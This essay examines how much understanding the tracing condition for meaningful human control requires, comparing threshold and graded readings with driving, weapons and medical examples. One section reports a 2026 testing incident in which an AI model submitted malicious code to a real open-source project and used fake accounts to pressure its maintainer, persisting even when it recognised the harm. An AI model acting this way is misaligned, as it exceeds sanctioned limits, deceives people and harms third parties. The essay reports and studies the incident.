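# How much understanding responsibility for autonomous systems requires: threshold and graded readings

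## The tracing condition and the responsibility gap it was meant to prevent

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task, such as driving a car or selecting a military target, without a person directing each step. When such a system injures someone, it can be hard to say who, if anyone, is morally responsible. One prominent proposal is to keep these systems under meaningful human control, the kind of control that keeps people morally responsible for what the systems do. Part of this proposal is the tracing condition, which requires a system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who properly understands the system and their own answerability for it. The philosophers who wrote the condition did not define "properly".

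### Control and knowledge

A person is morally responsible for something when they stand in the right relation to it for praise or blame to be appropriate. Causing it is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but their moral responsibility for it is in doubt.

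Most theorists accept at least two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. The control condition requires the right sort of control over one's actions, which force or coercion can take away. The knowledge condition, which philosophers usually call the "epistemic" condition, requires awareness of such things as what one is doing and the moral reasons that bear on it.

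The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse weakens if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button, because most philosophers think culpable ignorance is at most a partial excuse. Philosophers disagree about how much John has to foresee. Some hold that he must have believed Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt.

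### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines undermine control and knowledge together. His argument starts with ordinary machines, for which the manufacturer supplies an operating manual describing what the machine will do under normal use. An operator who has the manual can predict the machine's behavior, and so takes over both control of it and responsibility for it. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

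Nobody can write a complete manual of this kind for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each stretch of ground was to cross and uses those records to steer. It falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable, correctly written, and working from data the rover had gathered itself. Matthias also imagines an office elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great financial cost. Its maker could not have predicted or prevented that particular failure.

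The cases rest on an account of programmers losing control in stages. In a conventional program, they write every statement, and any error is theirs. A neural network stores what it has learned in a matrix of numerical weights, which, according to Matthias, people can probe with test inputs but cannot read directly. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, goes further by removing the distinction between training and use, so the machine has to make mistakes while in use to improve. In genetic programming, a process of simulated evolution writes the program itself.

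Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, sets out the argument that Matthias and later writers share. The machine cannot be responsible, because it lacks the necessary capacities. Its autonomy interferes with people's control over the outcome or with their ability to foresee it. Responsibility requires both, so no person is responsible either, although it seems that somebody ought to be. Köhler thinks this conclusion can be avoided, at least for machines that work under supervision. People are already responsible for what they do with animals they use as instruments, and these animals also act on their own to some extent.

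Philosophers now call such a case a responsibility gap, meaning a harm involving an autonomous system for which people cannot fittingly hold anyone, or enough of anyone, responsible. They disagree about whether "enough" belongs in the definition. Harms without a culprit are not new. If a remotely controlled rover with no learning software falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the loss. Matthias worried that such cases would become more common with machines that people are unwilling to give up.

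How far the argument succeeds depends a good deal on the dispute about foresight. The elevator's maker cannot foresee this executive's missed meeting, but surely knows that a machine that learns by trial and error will sometimes make mistakes. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge, for example that 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance, as no useful answer to the question of responsibility. Anyone who thinks general foresight is enough for responsibility will find this dismissal too hasty. Matthias also grants that the maker might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate matter.

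### Meaningful human control

The worry became pressing in the debate over autonomous weapons, where the campaign organisation Article 36 proposed that humans should ultimately remain in control of, and so morally responsible for, decisions about lethal force. The principle won wide agreement, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what it meant. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since that human may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even a real causal contribution is not enough if the person making it cannot appreciate what the system can do.

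The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, who may be designers or legislators as well as operators. If those reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background gave correct answers but tracked the wrong feature, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking does not guarantee decent conduct. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her reasons even though they are bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that in practice people may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond to the relevant features of the world. They do not suggest a comparable threshold for understanding when they discuss tracing.

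### From guidance control to tracing

Both conditions derive from guidance control, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of the control needed for responsibility. Fischer (2006) summarises the account in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*. A person has guidance control of an action when it comes from the person's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. A person can have guidance control even if they could not have done anything else.

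Reasons-responsiveness, which comes in degrees, means roughly that a person using the mechanism would recognise strong reasons to act differently, and could act on them, in a broad enough range of circumstances. Potent drugs or direct manipulation of the brain can destroy it. Ownership depends on how people see themselves. They make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, which requires them to see that their choices have effects in the world, accept that they are fair targets for reactions such as resentment and gratitude, and base both views on evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, knowing that the result is random, owns that way of deciding and cannot blame the coin for the outcome.

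Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the autonomous system as one more part of the mechanism through which people act. They rework reasons-responsiveness into tracking, with the help of Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and ownership into tracing. The name "tracing" comes from a different idea in the same literature, that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink, knowing they would drive. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, treat this kind of tracing as a separate component of their theory and use it for people who are to blame for their own addictions. The account of meaningful human control combines it with ownership and extends it from one person's past to a chain of people.

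The chain is easiest to see with an airline pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot ought to check beforehand whether the system will let him do what he may have to do. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he is not at fault, responsibility may trace further back, to designers who did not properly understand what they had built.

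The understanding requirement became much stronger when guidance control was extended from people to machines. Fischer presents guidance control as the freedom side of responsibility, as distinct from the knowledge side. Ownership requires only a few beliefs about oneself, so a person can own their deliberation without any idea of how deliberation works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven read ownership as requiring the agent to "properly understand and endorse" the mechanism. This addition is probably sensible, because nobody is familiar with a targeting system in the way that people are familiar with making up their own minds. But Fischer's theory doesn't require such understanding, so it provides no measure of what counts as proper.

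In its full form the tracing condition requires at least one person, somewhere in the system's design or use, who

(a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system is capable of and what effects its use may have in the world; and

(b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects and their own role.

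One person has to satisfy both clauses of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept that its use is their business but overrate the weapon because they lack training. Together, the two groups have all the required understanding, but no one person does, so there is a responsibility gap. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) finds the same pattern in cars with an autopilot mode. The manufacturer knows the car's limits but shifts responsibility to drivers through the terms and conditions, while the driver accepts responsibility but badly overestimates the car.

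Splitting knowledge among many people caused problems long before machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and overconfidence all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person. The tracing condition partly requires organisations to prevent such situations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone in the chain who is able and motivated to stop the harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards.

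The phrase "in a position to understand" is unclear. Taken literally, it covers a person who could have learned what the system does but never bothered, like John with his unread booklet. This reading also eases a problem with clause (b), which comes from the most disputed part of ownership. The philosopher Alfred Mele had described Phil, who comes to believe that nobody is ever morally responsible and so does not see himself as a fair target for resentment. Under the 1998 theory, Phil is therefore not responsible for what he does, and Fischer later said that he was willing to consider dropping the fair-target requirement. Phil can meet the tracing condition, since he is presumably in a position to understand what he denies. Yet the programmers in the weapons case are surely in that position too, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say they fail the condition because they do not feel responsible.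 The example therefore seems to require actual understanding, even though the wording requires only that a person could have understood.

### Responsible and blameworthy

Someone who meets every condition of responsibility may still deserve no blame. Fischer and Ravizza point out that people can be responsible for morally neutral acts. They also discuss Fred, another of Mele's characters, whose fear of leaving home has kept him indoors for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. His fear is not irresistible, since a raging fire would have driven him out, so they count him as responsible for staying in, but they would not blame him. Fischer and Ravizza say that their theory separates those who are responsible from those who are not, and that a theory of blameworthiness, meaning how much blame a person deserves, remains to be developed.

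Matthias does not distinguish responsibility from blameworthiness, and the distinction changes how one of the 2004 examples looks. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places that have no senior pathologist. Its designers deliberately made it err towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm, provided that the program's limitations were clearly known beforehand. But this programmer foresaw false alarms and accepted them for a good reason. It seems at least as natural to say that the programmer is responsible for the false alarm but not blameworthy, in which case the patient's distress is not evidence of a responsibility gap.

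### How much understanding is proper

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come closest to an answer when they discuss military commanders, who they say need a "sound understanding" of what their weapons do and where they fail. They take from Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, a list of six things that a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be nearby
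- its ability to comply with humanitarian law in that particular battlespace
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision
- whether the general's staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software
- how well its operators have been trained

Suppose a general understands four of these well and the other two only vaguely, and nobody else in the chain does better. The weapon then kills civilians in a way she could have foreseen had she understood one of those two properly. "At least one person who properly understands" reads like a test that she either passes or fails. But Matthias wrote that an operator with reduced control bears "less or no responsibility", which allows for either outcome, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later recast tracking and tracing as criteria for the extent to which a system is under meaningful human control. None of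 these sources specifies how much understanding would have been enough, or whether a general who falls short is partly responsible or not responsible at all.

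## How a person's understanding of a system can be partial

The general who is vague about two of the six points on Saxon's list lacks some of the facts about her weapon. She might instead have firm views on all six but be wrong about the weapon's range. Or she might have memorised every figure correctly without learning why the weapon becomes less accurate in heavy rain, so she would have to guess how fog affects it.

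People vary in how many of the relevant facts about a system they grasp and in how accurate their beliefs are. They also vary in how well they understand why the system behaves as it does and how well they can predict what it would do in new conditions.

### Facts, explanations and predictions

A person can often predict what a system will do without being able to explain it. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with people using a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator almost constantly, ready to override the car if it braked suddenly. Another braked by hand whenever the car was slow to react to a stop sign. Both could anticipate a fault and deal with it, and neither needed to know why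 it happened. The operating manuals in Matthias's argument provide much the same kind of knowledge.

A third driver had seen the car pick the faster lane so many times that they ruled out coincidence. This track record is reasonable evidence about lane changes on similar roads, but someone who has nothing else to go on can't tell which changes in conditions will make it useless.

Philosophers who study understanding tend to treat explanation as central to it. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), holds that to understand a subject is to grasp how a body of information fits together, including what explains what. A general who has only memorised figures has the information but not the connections. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), describes this grasp as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something happened can follow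 another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and work out what would follow in a similar case with slightly different facts. A person could have only some of these abilities, or have them all weakly. Hills's account also provides a fairly practical test. If an engineer tells a colleague why a car failed to brake for a stopped truck, the colleague can repeat the explanation at once but may be unable to say whether the car would brake for a parked fire engine.

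Practical skill complicates the question of what counts as understanding. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) apply the tracing condition to cars and count both know-how and theoretical knowledge. On their account, the more a person has of either, the more meaningfully they control the system. Some know-how, such as a feel for when the car is about to do something odd, is plainly a kind of understanding, but the ability to grab the wheel in time is closer to control. It is simpler to count recognising the need to step in as understanding and being able to do so as control, although a skilled driver may not experience these as separate.

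It also matters whether people know the limits of their understanding. A driver who is aware of not knowing whether the car can detect stopped trucks will probably watch the road. A driver who wrongly believes that the car brakes for everything is worse off, despite having a belief about the car that the first driver lacks. The number of beliefs a person has about a system would therefore be a poor measure of understanding, even if those beliefs could be counted.

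Clause (b) of the tracing condition, which concerns a person's own answerability, adds another way for understanding to be partial. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a warning that Tesla sent drivers before giving them the test software. Tesla cautioned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and that every driver was responsible for staying alert. It asked for particular care at blind corners, at intersections and in narrow spaces, but did not explain what might go wrong there. A driver who fully understood the warning would understand their own role quite well but the car's faults only in outline.

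### Understanding more, and understanding outright

People say that one mechanic understands brakes better than another, and they also say simply that a mechanic understands brakes. Kvanvig thinks understanding comes in degrees in a way that knowledge does not. That leaves the question of how much understanding a person needs before it is true to say, without qualification, that they understand.

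In *Understanding Phenomena* (2015), Christoph Kelp measures understanding against an ideal of complete and perfectly connected knowledge of a thing. People understand the thing to the degree that they approach this ideal, and they understand it outright if they come close enough to be likely to succeed at whatever tasks the context calls for. In *Explicating Objectual Understanding* (2019), Christoph Baumberger requires a person to be sufficiently committed to some theory of the subject. How well they understand the subject then depends on how well they grasp the theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified they are in relying on it. Context again sets the level at which they count as understanding outright.

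Under Baumberger's requirement of justification, a person's understanding can fall short even when her beliefs are accurate. Suppose a commander correctly believes that a weapon can't tell ambulances from trucks, but only because she dislikes the manufacturer and assumes the worst about everything it makes. Her belief is accurate but unjustified, since she would hold it even if the weapon could tell them apart.

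If Kelp and Baumberger are right about context, the same person can understand a system well enough for one purpose but not for another. A salesperson who can demonstrate every feature of a car understands it well enough to sell it, but not well enough to approve it for the motorway. Not everyone in the chain would need the same understanding, either. A supervising driver has to recognise when to take over, while a general has to decide whether to deploy a weapon at all, which is probably harder.

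None of this settles whether "properly understands" in the tracing condition sets a threshold. A rule can set a cutoff on a quantity that varies smoothly, such as a minimum height for a fairground ride. The theories of understanding also cover only when a person counts as understanding something, so they leave open what someone who falls short deserves.

Kelp's ideal is also hard to apply to learning machines. If full understanding meant knowing everything about a neural network with millions of weights, even its designers might score close to zero, barely above an ordinary user. A useful scale has to be narrower. For a given harm, the top of the scale could mean understanding everything about the system and its use that bears on harms of that kind.

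### An invented example: the car and the stopped truck

Suppose a car with driver assistance is driving on a motorway at 110 kilometres an hour. It stays in its lane and keeps its distance from other traffic, while the driver is supposed to supervise. A broken-down truck is stopped in the lane ahead. The car does not brake, the driver looks up too late, and the collision injures the person in the truck.

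Three people had something to do with the crash. In the table, a score of 0 for understanding means the person understood nothing relevant to crashes like this one, and 1 means they understood everything relevant. A score of 0 for control means they could have done nothing to prevent the crash, and 1 means they could easily and reliably have prevented it.

| Person | Understanding | Control |
|---|---|---|
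| Driver | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Test engineer | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Product manager | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the methods researchers use to score control and understanding. The point would be the same if the driver's understanding were 0.35 instead of 0.3. Each column adds up to 1.6 rather than 1 because the numbers are not shares of a total, and the driver could learn more about the car without anybody else knowing less.

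The driver has used the system for eight months. They know that it slows down when the traffic does, that it sometimes brakes late, and that they are supposed to keep watching. They don't know that it often fails to react to stationary vehicles. They could have braked or steered around the truck, but only if they had been watching during the few seconds it was visible.

The test engineer drove the car at stationary targets on a track and found that it failed to respond to many of them at high speed. She knows this is because the software ignores most stationary objects at that speed to keep the car from braking for road signs and bridges. She knows less about what drivers do once they get used to the system. She wrote a report recommending a lower speed limit for the feature. She could have argued harder for this or taken it to someone more senior, but she had no power to delay the release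 and no influence on the car that day.

The product manager read a one-page summary of that report, which mentioned "reduced performance" with stationary objects. He doesn't know how often the car fails to detect them or why. He has data from customers' cars and knows that many drivers look away from the road for long stretches. He could have delayed the release, capped the feature's speed, or paid for a better system to check that drivers are watching. His control is partial, because the company's directors might have overruled a cap or a delay, and drivers can ignore warnings.

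### Why two people may have no clear ranking

The engineer knows how the car fails, and the manager knows the conditions in which people use it. To foresee this particular crash, someone had to combine the two, since a car that misses stopped trucks is much less dangerous when its driver is watching the road. The table ranks the engineer's understanding of the system above the manager's, but the descriptions make that ranking less obvious.

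If one person understands a system's failures at least as well as another person does, and understands its conditions of use better, then the first person understands the system better overall, however much weight each kind of knowledge gets. If each person understands one of the two better, their ranking depends on the weights. Suppose the three people have the following scores, which are again invented.

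| Person | How the car fails | How people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Test engineer | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Product manager | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Let *w* be the weight on knowing how the car fails, so that

understanding = *w* × (how the car fails) + (1 − *w*) × (how people use it).

When *w* is 0.75, the overall scores are 0.3 for the driver, 0.8 for the engineer and 0.5 for the manager. When *w* is 0.25, the manager scores higher than the engineer, by 0.7 to 0.6. The two tie when *w* is 0.375, and the engineer scores higher above that. The manager scores higher than the driver whatever the weight, because he scores higher on both counts.

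There may be no correct way to weight the different parts of a person's understanding of a system, since investigators of the same crash can ask different questions about it. One who asks why the car didn't brake will care mostly about the failures, while one who asks why nobody was watching the road will care mostly about how people use the car.

Using a weighted average also means assuming that more of one kind of knowledge can make up for too little of another. That is doubtful, because an engineer who knew every fault in the car but believed that drivers never look away might see no danger. If each person's score were instead the lower of their two numbers, the engineer would have 0.5 and the manager 0.4, and her lead would shrink from 0.3 to 0.1. The single numbers are convenient for working through theories of responsibility, but the engineer's clear lead over the manager is an assumption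 built into them.

### Being in a position to understand

The numbers in the example measure what each person actually understood. A person can also meet the tracing condition by being "in a position to understand". The amount someone is in a position to understand can be much higher than the amount they actually understand, but it can never be lower, since anyone who understands something was in a position to.

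Later versions of the condition differ on whether a person must actually understand the system or only be able to. Santoni de Sio and colleagues require a person who "can" appreciate the system and their own role. In the 2025 interview study, Suryana and colleagues describe someone who understands how the system functions and accepts moral responsibility for its behaviour. A driver who never read Tesla's warning, but easily could have, may satisfy the first description but does not satisfy the second.

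How good a position someone is in to understand a system depends on whether the information exists, whether they can get it and understand it, and whether they have a reason to look for it. The product manager was in an excellent position, because the full test report was on the company's server and its author worked down the corridor. The driver's position depends on the handbook. If it has a clear paragraph about stationary vehicles, the driver could have learned the most important fact in ten minutes. If it has only a general warning to stay alert, reading it would have taught the driver nothing about trucks. The driver's actual understanding is 0.3 in both cases.

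Whether someone has a reason to look is the hardest of these to judge. Earlier research that Suryana and colleagues review found that people who use reliable driver assistance for a long time often start to watch the road like passengers, and some have even fallen asleep. Months of uneventful driving make a driver less likely to think of opening the handbook, even though it is still available. It therefore seems too generous to say that people are in a position to understand whatever they could look up, but requiring that something prompt them to look seems too strict.

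### What the testers knew in July 2026

Even experts whose job is to study a system can understand it unevenly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked several models to break into a simulated computer network. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The testers understood parts of their set-up well. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. But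 they did not anticipate that a model would use the access against real people. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some of the testers' prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no solution within its rules, which the testers had not intended.

It is harder to say what the testers could have understood. Anthropic attributed the incident partly to two tendencies, reasoning biased towards finishing a task and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the company had already described both in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's behaviour. But when Anthropic discussed similar incidents elsewhere, it said that the earlier cards had described milder forms. Someone who had read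 the cards carefully could therefore have known about the tendencies without expecting anything this severe.

Questioning the model might not have helped much. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the attack with simulated tools and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. In a set of 100 other simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect that its training favoured completing tasks, but they lacked enough information about that training to be confident of the cause.

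## The threshold reading: a person has enough understanding or does not

Understanding comes in degrees, but a condition can still depend only on whether a person has enough of it. On the threshold reading, someone who understands too little does not satisfy the tracing condition at all, and someone who understands enough satisfies it completely. Let *U* stand for how well a person understands the system and *A* for how well they understand their own answerability for it. A system then satisfies the tracing condition if at least one person has

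*U* ≥ *t* and *A* ≥ *a*,

where *t* and *a* are the minimum levels. If *t* is 0.7, a driver whose understanding improves from 0.2 to 0.6 is probably a safer driver but still does not qualify.

People above the threshold can deserve different amounts of blame. Two commanders may both understand a weapon well enough to be responsible for a strike, but one may deserve much more blame because she ignored a warning. The threshold reading only rules out the idea that someone below the threshold is slightly responsible because they understood a little.

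### What the 2018 wording supports

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't explicitly set a threshold for understanding, but their wording suggests one. It is hard to check whether "at least one" person understands the system unless each person either counts as understanding it or doesn't. "Proper" understanding also sounds like understanding that is adequate for some purpose. Neither point is decisive, since a basketball coach can ask for at least one tall player without believing that height is all or nothing.

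Their case of the programmers and the commanders is better evidence. The programmers know the weapon's limits but do not feel answerable for its use. The commanders feel answerable but overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is "arguably a responsibility gap", because no one satisfies the tracing condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's text slightly favours the threshold reading, and the commanders are the strongest evidence for it. They presumably know quite a lot about the weapon, so they would be partly responsible if partial understanding brought partial responsibility, yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not treat them as partly responsible. The programmers are weaker evidence, because a graded view that required both kinds of understanding could also assign them very little responsibility. Requiring one person to have both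 kinds is also compatible with a graded view. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe better training as a way to "enhance" meaningful human control, which is an odd word to use if a system either has such control or lacks it.

The threshold reading does not specify where the threshold is. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether a person only has to know how a system typically behaves or needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. He answers that the framework for meaningful human control is deliberately vague, so that people can adapt it to different kinds of system. If so, cars and weapons may have different thresholds, and someone still has to set them.

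### Writers who ask for a minimum

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) set an explicit threshold in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*. They hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome if and only if they know "some minimum subset of facts" about what they are doing and have a minimum level of control over it. Someone who falls short of either minimum escapes responsibility only if the shortfall is not their fault.

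Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. A diagnostic AI, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that it is benign. He has perhaps disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. The AI is a black box, meaning nobody can see how it reaches its conclusions, so the radiologist had no way to tell that this was one of its mistakes.

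Lang and colleagues think the gap removes only some of the radiologist's responsibility, such as responsibility for anticipating where the AI's errors will fall. This view is compatible with a threshold, although it looks graded, because a person can meet the minimum for one thing and not for another. The radiologist might be fully responsible for failing to ask a colleague and not responsible at all for failing to predict this particular error.

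The language of thresholds is older in discussions of control. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats at a United Nations meeting, Roff and Moyes (2016) report that people have mainly used "meaningful human control" to describe a threshold of necessary control. They say that control depends partly on the user's understanding of the intended outcome, the technology, and the context in which it will operate.

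### The argument from fairness

The simplest reason to want a minimum is that it seems unfair to blame people for dangers they could not see. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if it was reasonable to expect them to do something about it.
2. This is reasonable to expect only of someone who understood the system well enough to see the danger, or who would have done so with the effort they owed.
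3. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone who falls below that level, however closely they were involved.

Kozlovski discusses a case that fits this argument well. Herbert, a hiring executive, rejects an applicant named April on the recommendation of an accredited software system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe that it isn't, and he cannot inspect its reasoning. Baum and colleagues, who devised this version of the case in 2022, hold that an agent is responsible for a decision only if the agent has "sufficient epistemic access" to it, which means roughly being in a position to know what one is really doing. They conclude that Herbert is not accountable for the discrimination, meaning that he is not an appropriate target for blame.

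Courts may also care whether a person meets the threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that legal responsibility without the relevant knowledge and control may be "morally unfair" and hard to enforce. Military law already has a comparable minimum for control. According to Roff and Moyes, under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander who lacks effective control over her subordinates is not responsible for negligently failing to prevent their crimes.

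I think most people would accept this argument for someone like Herbert, who had no inkling of the bias.

This argument is less convincing when applied to people who partly understand the system. A driver who knows only that the car sometimes brakes late can see some danger in looking away. The argument therefore supports a fairly low threshold, and it is compatible with the floor-plus-scale view, on which responsibility increases with understanding above the minimum.

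### Moral crumple zones

Another argument for a minimum is that people are already inclined to blame the operator after an accident. Nearly every operator understands something about the machine they work with, so if any understanding brought some responsibility, there would be grounds for blaming the operator after nearly every accident.

Elish (2019) describes this inclination in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish means more than ordinary scapegoating, because the way people design and certify the system helps make the operator look like its only faulty part.

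One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error.

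Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that the sensors were prone to icing and had begun to replace them on other aircraft, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

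Requiring a minimum of understanding for responsibility would protect the operators at Three Mile Island from blame better than the pilots of Air France Flight 447. The operators lacked a crucial fact about the state of the reactor. The pilots, according to Elish, should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, since lowering the nose in a stall is a basic principle of flying. They were hindered by confusing feedback, panic, and skills weakened by disuse, which are largely problems of control. Protecting people like them also requires a threshold for control.

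Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose manufacturer took much of the blame. Its operators could learn that it had malfunctioned only from patients who reported pain, whereas the reactor and aircraft crews could tell that something was wrong. These are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that partial understanding makes an operator easier to blame, which is a reason to worry about letting a little understanding count toward responsibility.

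Elish does not defend the threshold reading, though. She objects that responsibility is out of proportion to control, which could also be remedied by making blame proportionate. But a minimum requirement for understanding is harder to abuse. If investigators may assign an operator "a little" responsibility, they can always find grounds to do so, and the public may not notice the qualification.

The same concern arises from a 2018 crash in Arizona, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. A preliminary federal report later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off. The driver was also open to criticism, because she had been looking down,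 possibly at a video. Kozlovski argues that a company cannot satisfy the tracing condition just by naming the safety driver as the responsible person. The driver also needs suitable training and a system that gives her a realistic chance to act.

### A test that a system can fail

Designers and regulators have a practical reason to want a threshold. They have to decide whether to release a system, and knowing that somebody understands it to some extent doesn't help them decide, because that is true of almost every system. Roff and Moyes point out that making policy generally requires drawing boundaries, which simplifies a complex reality.

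On the threshold reading, a commander could follow every step of a procedure correctly and still have too little understanding to be responsible. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that autonomous weapons can remain under sufficient control if commanders follow a targeting procedure like NATO's before deploying them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that requiring commanders to assess a weapon does not make them able to assess it. They doubt that commanders today satisfy either clause of the tracing condition.

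The European Union's AI Act uses a similar phrase in Article 14, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some uses of biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

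An earlier draft was stricter. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes the proposed law as requiring overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. Read literally, the draft set a requirement that overseers of many systems could never meet, because nobody fully understands a large neural network. The later wording, "properly", is more realistic but less definite.

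Article 14 covers the people who oversee a system in use, while anyone in the chain of design and use can satisfy the tracing condition. Article 14 aims to prevent harm and does not settle who is morally responsible afterwards. It also requires providers to make understanding possible, which is close to the idea of being "in a position to understand", so a provider could comply even if a particular overseer never bothered to learn.

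These requirements do not apply yet. Under an amending law signed in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The law's full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

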